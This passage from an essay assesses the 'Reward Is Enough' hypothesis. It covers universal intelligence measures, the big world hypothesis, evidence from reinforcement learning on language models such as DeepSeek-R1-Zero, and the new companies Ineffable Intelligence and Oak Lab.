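Roitblat also argues more generally that in reinforcement learning, reward can make an action more frequent only if the agent can already produce it. A mouse thrown into a cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat, however much it would gain. Evolution needed many generations of mutation and recombination, the mixing of the parents' genes, to supply variations for natural selection to act on. In AI, he writes, the program's designers supply the variations.

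His example from psychology is the equipment behaviourists used to reward rats with food for pressing a lever, and pigeons for pecking a lighted disc. Rats in a bare box tend to touch a lever anyway, and researchers later found that pigeons will peck a lighted disc in a dark box without any reward. The experimenters had happened to choose actions the animals were already inclined to perform, which made reward look more powerful than it was.

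The argument is strongest when applied to elementary actions. Reward could not have given AlphaZero a move that was not on its list, or given the mouse wings. But a short list of actions can be combined into a very large number of strategies. A Go board has 361 points, so there are 361 possible first moves, about 130,000 ways to play the first two and more than 10²⁵ ways to play the first ten. Nobody wrote out the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero came to play, so in that sense reward helped create new behaviour by building long sequences out of familiar moves.

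Something still had to produce variations for reward to act on. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, and its search kept proposing alternatives. Sutton recognises this requirement in his current work. He told Sequoia Capital that neural networks start with random connections, and that ordinary training gradually uses up this variety. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, therefore keeps adding units with random connections, and ordinary training determines which are useful. He calls this "generate and test".

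Roitblat and Sutton agree that selection needs a source of variety. They disagree about whether designers can supply it in a general form, as a steady stream of random units, or must supply much of the solution. "Reward Is Enough" leaves the learning algorithm open, so a general source, as part of that algorithm, would do little harm to its claim. Its claim about learning would be harder to defend if every new field needed its own carefully chosen set of possible behaviours.

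### Innate knowledge and the cost of repeating evolution

"Reward Is Enough" explicitly allows for innate knowledge, as in its example of the newborn gazelle, although Roitblat attributes to it the view that learning starts from a blank slate. Silver and colleagues add that useful prior knowledge is hard to construct, and they expect agents to rely more on learning as environments become richer and lives longer.

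This is a reasonable account of animals, but it makes "enough" less informative for machines. If a designer may build in whatever the environment requires before learning starts, much of a success could be due to the designer. Sutton sees no conflict between prior and learned knowledge, and told Sequoia Capital that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge. He said future robots need not learn from scratch, because people could copy an experienced robot and let the copy continue learning. That would save a lot of time, but the first robot would still need a starting point.

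Designers could try to let simulated evolution produce that starting point instead of designing it themselves. In TechTalks, Ben Dickson described a trade-off between the computing power this would need and the complexity of the simulation's initial state. A simulation that began with the earliest life, about 4 billion years ago, would need a vast amount of computing power, and scientists do not know exactly what the Earth was like then. Starting 8 million years ago would cut the simulated time by a factor of 500, but the designers would then have to describe millions of species that had evolved together, and leaving out any one might change the outcome.

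Dickson suspects that only a simulation at the scale of quantum physics would be accurate. That much accuracy is unnecessary if the aim is to produce some intelligent agent rather than to reproduce human history exactly. A reader of his article replied that one would need to simulate only the things that affect the learner, but it is hard to know in advance which things those are. If a designer leaves out the leaves on the forest floor, for example, a simulated squirrel can't learn to hide nuts under them. Simplifying the world also weakens the evidence from evolution, because intelligence emerged on Earth and might not emerge in a simpler version of it.

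Starting with a modern robot in a modern kitchen would avoid evolution altogether, but Dickson points out that this brings in human knowledge in two ways. People designed the drawer handles, cupboards and floors to suit human hands and legs, so a robot with wheels might be unable to get past an overturned chair. A robot that starts with limbs, cameras and a loudspeaker also has prior knowledge built into its body. Dickson concludes that practical systems have to trade off the complexity of the environment, the design of the reward and the design of the agent.

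### Averaging over every computable environment

Someone who did not want to choose an environment could, in theory, use all of them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their range includes every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe, as long as the total reward it pays out never exceeds 1. The intelligence of an agent π is

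Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all these environments, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity. Complexity here means the length, in bits, of the shortest program that specifies the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most.

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers would give 58. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low under the measure because it can do nothing except play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

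Legg and Hutter also describe a very complex environment, with many relationships between actions and observations, where the reward is always the maximum whatever the agent does. An agent that does nothing is optimal there. Like the pebble collector with a weak arm, it gains nothing from the complexity of its environment.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding the shortest program that specifies an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some programs run for ever, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance (the halting problem). *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests replacing Legg and Hutter's weights with ones that favour environments a computer can simulate quickly. Legg and Joel Veness devised a way to estimate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), where they accept that the original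 definition is not suitable for testing real agents directly.

Legg and Hutter's score also depends on the choice of reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Switching machines changes every complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many purposes. But each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight in the score, so a 20-bit difference can change that weight by a factor of about a million.

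Suppose there were only two environments, a coin-guessing game and chess. One agent earns 0.60 at the coin game and 0 at chess, while another earns 0.59 at the coin game and the maximum of 1 at chess. The chess-friendly machine in the table has chess almost built in and needs a longer program for the coin game.

| Reference machine | Bits for coin game | Bits for chess | Score of coin specialist | Score of all-rounder |
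|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 30 | 0.000586 | 0.000576 |
| Chess-friendly | 25 | 5 | 0.00000002 | 0.03125 |

Both rows have the same agents and games, but the ranking is reversed. On the ordinary machine, perfect chess is worth less than a tiny advantage at guessing coin flips.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the measure "entirely subjective" and prove that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. In their example, an agent's first action determines whether it receives a reward of 1 for ever or 0 for ever. A legitimate reference machine can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent that happens to choose the right first action then scores above 0.999, whatever it does afterwards, and every other agent scores below 0.001. By a similar construction, they show that a policy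 of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness that would exclude such machines, though Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. They report that one attempt, which compared how easily machines can simulate one another, failed because the calculation it relied on has no solution. Not all the bad machines are very exotic, either. One of them makes an ideal agent follow an arbitrary policy unless its expected reward falls below 0.001, yet it can run any program written for the normal machine with only about ten extra bits.

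Averaging therefore replaces the choice of an environment with the choice of a reference machine. It also gives simple environments the most weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. In the 2021 argument, Silver and colleagues expect general intelligence to come from a single environment as complicated as the natural world, and such an environment would add almost nothing to the score.

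*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still treats universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Silver and colleagues (2021) describe such frameworks as theoretical and incomputable, and present reinforcement learning as a practical formulation of intelligence "in a given environment". This is fair, but it leaves open who supplies the environment.

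### A world larger than any agent

The simplest answer is to use the real world, which nobody has to design. Javed and Sutton describe what this involves in their big world hypothesis, which holds that in many problems the environment is far larger and more complex than the agent. In its summary of Javed's 2023 talk on the hypothesis, the Alberta AI institute Amii (2023) writes that such an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data.

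Sutton gave Sequoia Capital a reason for believing this. The world contains many other agents, so it must be more complex than any one of them. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and its approximation should suit the part it is currently in. Suppose a squirrel can remember 100 trees in a forest of 10,000, and moves to a new area of 100 trees every season. If it stops learning after the first season, its memory will be useless for the rest of the year. If it spends the first quarter of each season learning the new trees, it will know its surroundings for the other three-quarters.

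A squirrel or robot is part of its environment and smaller than it, unlike AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but no computer could run it. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that agents like AIXI exist outside their environment and must be larger than it.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, state the hypothesis mathematically. Earlier researchers had usually made the agent small by limiting its memory, computing power or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues consider such limits somewhat arbitrary, and instead place the agent inside its environment. Their environment resembles Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Such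 a grid can carry out any computation, so some finite patch can act as an agent that takes in observations, changes its internal state and produces actions. Because the grid is endless, the agent never outgrows its environment, however much capacity its designers add.

A world of this kind suits the 2021 hypothesis because there is always more to learn that might bring more reward. But it is a problem for the necessity claim, which concerns agents that earn the most reward possible. Sutton says that no agent in a big world can be called optimal. The claim therefore has to be about the best an agent of a given size can do.

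Even in the real world, people still decide whether a robot starts in a kitchen or on a farm, and what it can sense and do there. Experience also accumulates slowly. A kitchen robot that needed ten minutes for each attempt at a task would take 93 years to make as many attempts as the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. A thousand robots that shared their experience could finish in about five weeks, but someone would have to build them and deal with their mistakes.

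### Worlds that people or machines generate

Simulation is faster, and developers already use it widely, but someone has to decide what the simulation contains. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data, which is generated by programs rather than collected from the world, is "just a big mistake". He expects the program that generates the data to be small compared with reality. For example, he thinks no such program could supply data about what his interviewers were thinking, which mattered to him in that conversation.

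Javed objects that someone has to tell good data from bad, because it is easy to write a program that produces large amounts of harmful data. He asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies went on holiday. He gave the example of a drone that flies by echolocation. Experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly before a developer could generate suitable data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need that work done first.

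Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, replied that developers can measure whether new data improves a model and use the results to choose the data. This is partly right, but somebody still has to write the generator and decide which results to measure. She also pointed out that many newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads, which she understood to be very effective. Javed did not dispute this, but replied that large teams of engineers had to build the simulators, find where they differed from real roads and correct them, and that developers cannot do this for every problem. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen when the car drives on real roads.

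The example shows that a simulated world can be useful without fully matching reality. Javed and Sutton's stronger point is that an agent should learn a simulator from its own experience, because the agent can then fix an error as soon as its predictions fail, without waiting for a person to notice.

People may also be a less permanent bottleneck than Javed suggests. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems are already helping to select or create better training data for their successors. They add that training agents on data they generate themselves, in simulation and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of high-quality data relatively smoothly.

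There is also a theoretical case for generated worlds. According to the platonic representation hypothesis, models become more alike as they grow because they converge on a single accurate representation of reality. If so, a large enough model could generate a series of training worlds that comes to follow the same underlying rules as the real one, and an agent trained there should work in the real world without further practice. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the big world hypothesis, under which every such series would leave something out and the agent would have to keep learning in the real world. Testing how agents perform when they move from generated worlds to the real one could help to decide between the two views.

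So far, programs that generate training worlds have worked within limits that people set. DeepMind's XLand produced thousands of worlds automatically, but its designers decided which kinds of objects and goals could appear in them.

A more radical approach is to let the agent produce its own challenges. Lewandowski and colleagues built a test in which an agent seeks "interactivity", meaning increasingly complex behaviour that it can still learn to predict from its past. They measure this by comparing the agent's prediction errors with those of a copy that has stopped learning. The agent scores well if it keeps steering itself into experiences that it can learn to predict but that the copy would predict badly. Because the agent changes its own behaviour, it always has something new to learn.

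Deep nonlinear networks, the type behind most modern AI, had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks, a simpler type, sustained more of it as the researchers made them larger. Nobody had to design a series of worlds for these agents, but Lewandowski and colleagues chose the objective, the learning algorithm and the networks. The objective also didn't reward achieving anything in an outside world, so an agent could become very good at surprising and then predicting itself without learning anything about kitchens, forests or people.

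## Has learning from reward alone worked in practice?

AI systems have become far more general since 2021, but their success is only indirect evidence for the learning claim, which is that powerful reinforcement learners in rich environments will become intelligent. The developers of the strongest general models use reinforcement learning heavily, though they apply it to a network that has already learned a great deal by predicting text.

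### Prediction first, then reward

The first stage of building such a model is pretraining, in which a neural network processes trillions of words, most of them written by people, and learns to predict each next word from the ones before it. To predict well, it has to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning, since all of these affect what people write next. The network can then continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions correctly, because people also write wrong answers.

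Developers then usually show the model examples of good answers and train it by reward. The model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score may come from a program that checks the answer, or from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI measured the effect of these later stages on versions of GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). People preferred the answers of a model with only 1.3 billion parameters that had gone through this further training to those of the largest GPT-3, which had not. The training had taught the small model to use what it knew to do what people asked, though it did not know more about the world than the larger one.

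One can also describe pretraining as reward maximisation by treating prediction accuracy as the reward, but Silver and colleagues count prediction as a rival objective. By their classification, today's leading models are therefore evidence about reward added to prediction, not about reward alone.

### What reward added to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran an unusually clear test of the reward stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reward without first showing it examples of good answers, producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The training tasks, such as mathematics and programming problems, had answers that a computer could check. The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for setting out its reasoning separately from that answer, but nobody scored the reasoning itself.

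For each question, the model produced a group of attempts, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets 4 of 16 attempts right. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing about how to answer the question.

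During training, the model's share of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts. The model's reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and to go back when an approach failed. Its reasoning also mixed languages and was often hard to read, so DeepSeek added written examples when it trained the more polished DeepSeek-R1.

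The result is impressive, but it depended on the base model already getting 15.6 per cent of answers right. If the base model had that chance on every question, 93 per cent of its groups of 16 would include at least one correct attempt. An untrained network would almost never earn a reward. Suppose it chooses at random among 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the correct answer is five tokens long. Its chance of producing that answer is 1 in 10²⁵, so at a billion attempts a second it would need about 300 million years to succeed once. Silver and colleagues would not propose rewarding only complete answers, since they expect natural environments to reward partial success. But the calculation shows why this model, despite the "Zero" in its name, did not start from random behaviour as AlphaGo Zero did.

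Some of the reasoning habits that appeared later may also have come from pretraining. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that the web pages in their pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model could have learned indirectly.

### Did the base model already have the ability?

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether reward training of this kind teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given enough attempts, often tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, programming and reasoning about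 images.

The ranking of a base model and its reward-trained version can reverse as more attempts are allowed. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem on 20 per cent of its attempts and a hard one on 1 per cent. After reward training, it solves the easy problem on 90 per cent of its attempts but never solves the hard one. The table gives each model's average chance of solving a problem within the number of attempts allowed.

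| Attempts allowed | Base model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 31.5% | 50% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that reward had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and had narrowed the range of solutions it tried. The improvement at one attempt is very useful in practice, because a model that needs 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one is right. But the claim about learning depends on where the ability came from, and this experiment suggests that it came mostly from prediction.

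Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. They trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for much longer on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It outperformed its base model whether the two were given few attempts or many, and it solved some puzzles that the base model failed on every attempt.

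A new ability might be a new combination of old ones. For instance, a model that can already reverse a string and double its letters might learn from reward to do both in turn. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that the model could not have seen them in pretraining. They first taught the model each function separately, then trained it with reward on pairs of functions. It learned to apply one function to the result of another, including in pairs it had never seen, and this skill carried over to longer chains.

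In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they controlled every stage of training and knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reward training produced real gains, even when models had 128 attempts per problem, but only on problems at the edge of what the model could do. The gains vanished on problems that pretraining had already covered or that were too far beyond it. To apply its reasoning in an unfamiliar type of setting, a model also needed at least a little exposure to that setting in pretraining.

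Their result explains much of the disagreement, because an experimenter who chooses problems that are too easy or too hard will find that reward adds nothing. Zhang and Khattab's 2026 work on harnesses found that a model can handle an unfamiliar task if software divides it into familiar parts, which also suggests that new abilities depend heavily on old components. The evidence partly supports the learning claim, since reward can extend what a model can do, but in all these experiments it started from components the model had acquired by other means.

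### Attempts without pretraining

The learning claim needs evidence from agents that start without this help. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, provides some of the strongest evidence of this kind. The team used a successor to XLand that could generate an enormous number of tasks in simulated three-dimensional rooms. Many tasks had hidden rules. For example, bringing two objects together might turn them into a third. The agent had several tries at each task and a memory of what had happened so far.

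After a very large amount of training by reward, the agent could experiment in an unfamiliar task, work out the rule and use it on its next try, adapting about as quickly as people did. It learned this broad skill without human demonstrations or text, but the skill covers only the family of tasks that the designers' program could generate, and the agent never had to hold a conversation.

Researchers have also tried to teach agents language by reward, on a much smaller scale. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) trained an agent that saw a simulated room and earned reward for following short written instructions to go to a certain object. It learned what the words meant and could follow instructions that combined them in new ways. But the researchers wrote the instructions in a small artificial language and trained the agent to predict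 parts of its own experience as well as to earn reward.

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues let agents invent a language instead. One agent saw an object with a shape, a colour and a style, and another had to find out two of these properties by exchanging symbols with the first. Both earned reward when the answer was right. When the agents had plenty of symbols, they developed codes that worked well but were little like human language. For example, an agent might use one symbol for a whole object, such as a solid red square, without having any symbol for "red". Symbols for separate properties appeared only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and one agent's memory.

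These experiments illustrate the gap in the 2021 paper's account of language, which mostly assumes that listeners already understand words. Reward led the agents to communicate, but not in anything like English. Among English speakers, an agent would have a reason to learn English, but it would then be learning from human language as well as from reward.

Even in games, learning from scratch has not always been practical. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating recorded human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reported that imitation alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked human players, and further training by reward raised that to 99.8 per cent. The researchers also used human games to guide exploration during the reward stage, because a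 program trying random actions would rarely find a sensible strategy. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without demonstrations, but its designers rewarded twelve steps in the process.

### The case that prediction supplied the knowledge

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has long argued that reward carries too little information to be the main source of learning. In a 2016 talk he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning by prediction from unlabelled data was the cake itself, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry.

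A rough calculation illustrates his point. DeepSeek pretrained the base model of R1-Zero on 14.8 trillion tokens. Suppose each token teaches a network one bit of information. An attempt marked only as right or wrong provides at most one bit, so a model would need at least 14.8 trillion marked attempts to get as much information. But some bits are more useful than others. AlphaGo Zero received one result per game and mastered Go in 4.9 million games, although its search also gave it a suggested move to learn from in every position.

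LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which includes a short passage headed "Reward is not enough". He proposed an agent that learns a model of the world mostly by watching, as a baby learns that unsupported objects fall. The agent would use this model to plan, simulating actions instead of trying them in reality. It would also have built-in costs resembling pain or hunger, and choose actions that it predicts will keep them low.

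His position partly overlaps with the 2021 paper's. One could easily write an agent's goal of avoiding pain and hunger as a reward, and Silver and colleagues allow an agent to learn by predicting its observations if this helps it earn reward later. The two sides disagree mainly about whether agents learn more from prediction or from reward, and the results of the past five years favour LeCun.

The evidence does not favour Yann LeCun in every respect, because he never thought that predicting text would be enough. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which aims to build models of the physical world. He still calls language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, although they have become far more capable than he expected.

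### The case that imitation runs out

Silver and colleagues wrote in 2021 that language modelling "by itself may not be sufficient" for the full range of linguistic abilities, and gave four reasons. Language models now do much of what they thought might be missing:

| Doubt in 2021 | What models do now | How developers achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| People use language together with sight, sound and gesture | Take in images and speech, and operate computers | Prediction on images and sound as well as text, then reward |
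| People speak in order to have an effect | Carry out requests, and persuade | Examples and reward after pretraining |
| The value of words depends on the speaker's situation | Adapt to the documents and messages in front of them | Mainly prediction, which teaches a model to use context |
| New events outrun any collection of text | Search for new information and test their own programs | Tools and reward, but usually without lasting changes to the model |

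These systems do not refute the 2021 statement, because it includes the words "by itself" and nearly all of them have had further training. But the paper presented such abilities as reasons to begin with reward, whereas developers obtained them by beginning with prediction. Prediction contributed a great deal to the first and third rows. The second row fits the paper best, because prediction alone made models fluent but did not make them reliably pursue a purpose.

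Sutton has since called language models both a good and a bad example of his bitter lesson. He told Sequoia Capital that they benefited enormously from more computing power, as the lesson predicts, but rely on human text, which is finite and will eventually hold them back. He has also criticised them as incapable of real discovery. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs.

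AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is evidence against the strong version of this criticism. Its language models propose changes to a computer program, another program scores each result, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best known method had needed 49 since 1969. AlphaEvolve made this discovery using models trained largely on human text. But it also had an automatic evaluator, which Sutton said such models lack, so the example supports his view that discovery requires a test of the result.

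AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that Silver worked on, proves theorems in a formal language. In their 2025 essay on experience, Silver and Sutton wrote that it started with about a hundred thousand proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Together with a geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof went well beyond the human examples, but it too began with pretraining.

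Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed also object that a language model usually stops learning when its developers release it. Sonya Huang, one of their interviewers at Sequoia Capital, replied that a model remembers facts about its user and learns from the conversation. Sutton answered that the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, never change. He thinks an agent should keep forming new concepts throughout its life, as a network does during pretraining.

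Huang then offered the programming tool Cursor as an exception. Cursor's developers described in 2025 how they retrain its Tab model, which suggests code as a programmer types, on the responses of users. The model earns 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

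0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance is above 25 per cent. Cursor reported that the retrained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and that users accepted them 28 per cent more often. Javed agreed that this was continual learning, but considered it inefficient because the company combines data from many users into one shared update. He would prefer to teach his own copy of a model something specific.

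The two sides also disagree about how people learn. Huang pointed out that squirrels are wonderful at jumping between trees but cannot prove theorems, and that people go to school to learn to do so. Sutton replied that school accounts for a tiny part of what people learn. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the child which muscles to move to say it. Javed added that someone with a different body who copied Sutton's exact mouth movements would make the wrong sound.

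The argument is convincing for speech and movement, and it also suggests why imitation works so well for text. A language model produces words, so each human sentence is an example of the kind of output it should give. A robot watching a person doesn't see the motor commands it would need to make the same movement.

### Ineffable Intelligence

In 2026, two of the paper's four authors were running companies that aimed to build agents able to learn from their own experience. David Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (2026) reported that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe. By September Silver had recruited six co-founders, three of whom (Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk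 Oh) had worked with him on AlphaStar.

Ineffable is the closest thing to a direct test of the learning claim. Sequoia Capital co-led its funding. In the firm's investment announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin write that Silver is building a "superlearner" that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining or human data. They forecast that such a system could rediscover and then surpass human language, science and mathematics, and derive the laws of physics for itself.

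As investors, Huang and Lin have an interest in the company's success, and the results they offer as evidence come from Silver's years at DeepMind. They report that removing human data and learning purely by self-play raised AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. This overstates what removing the human data achieved. The 2017 article on AlphaGo Zero gives these ratings:

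| Program | Started from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games, so most of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee did not depend on giving up those games. The remaining difference of 327 Elo points is large. At that difference, AlphaGo Zero should win about 87 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Master, and it won 89 of 100. AlphaGo Master also had some hand-designed features, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the human games.

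Huang and Lin say the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Someone has to build that world, but Sutton has called synthetic data a mistake because any simulation is tiny compared with reality. The project will also need a great deal of computing power. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable had chosen Google to supply it, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. As of June 2026, the company had no product. When Kahn asked about the new co-founders in September, it confirmed their appointment but declined to say more.

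### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab on 13 July 2026, when they left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the video-game programmer John Carmack. According to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026), Sutton considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas. Cole's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) describes algorithms that learn from experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying it. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that can learn and plan on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

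That is very little power for a network of this size, only 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per parameter per second. Reading one byte from the fast memory chips in today's AI processors takes around 30 picojoules, so the agent could not read every parameter once a second on such hardware. It would need new hardware, or a way of using only a small part of the network at a time.

Sutton outlined his design in *The Oak Architecture*, a talk at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, the name stands for Options and Knowledge, and the agent starts with no specific knowledge of its world. An option is a way of behaving that continues until some condition is met. The agent would repeatedly go through five steps, which a kitchen robot might follow like this:

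1. It constructs a feature, such as whether the sink is empty.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing this about.
3. It learns an option for emptying the sink.
4. It learns a model that predicts what follows from using the option, such as how long it takes and where the dishes end up.
5. It uses the model to plan, treating "empty the sink" as a single move.

The robot could then build further features and options on top of these, which would give it the self-discovered abstractions that Javed considers missing from present systems. This approach would also make subgoals part of the agent's design, whereas "Reward Is Enough" argues that they would emerge from a single reward.

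Sutton also wants each weight in the network to have its own learning speed, which the agent would adjust from experience. Weights that hold lasting knowledge could then change slowly while others change fast. This is meant to help with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old knowledge as it learns something new. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the problem is "totally curable".

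The best published evidence for his approach predates the company and concerns a related problem, continual learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks. In one experiment, each task was to tell two new kinds of picture apart. Ordinary networks became worse at learning new tasks, and by the 2,000th they did about as well as a much simpler linear network. Continual backprop, which keeps introducing random units, kept the networks able to learn. However, the picture tasks came with correct labels, so they did not test learning from reward.

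Cole gives no funding figure for Oak Lab and says it is in its earliest stages. Sutton told his hosts at Sequoia Capital that he had talked to them that day about investing.

Javed is less strict about pretraining than Silver's investors say Silver is. He told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.
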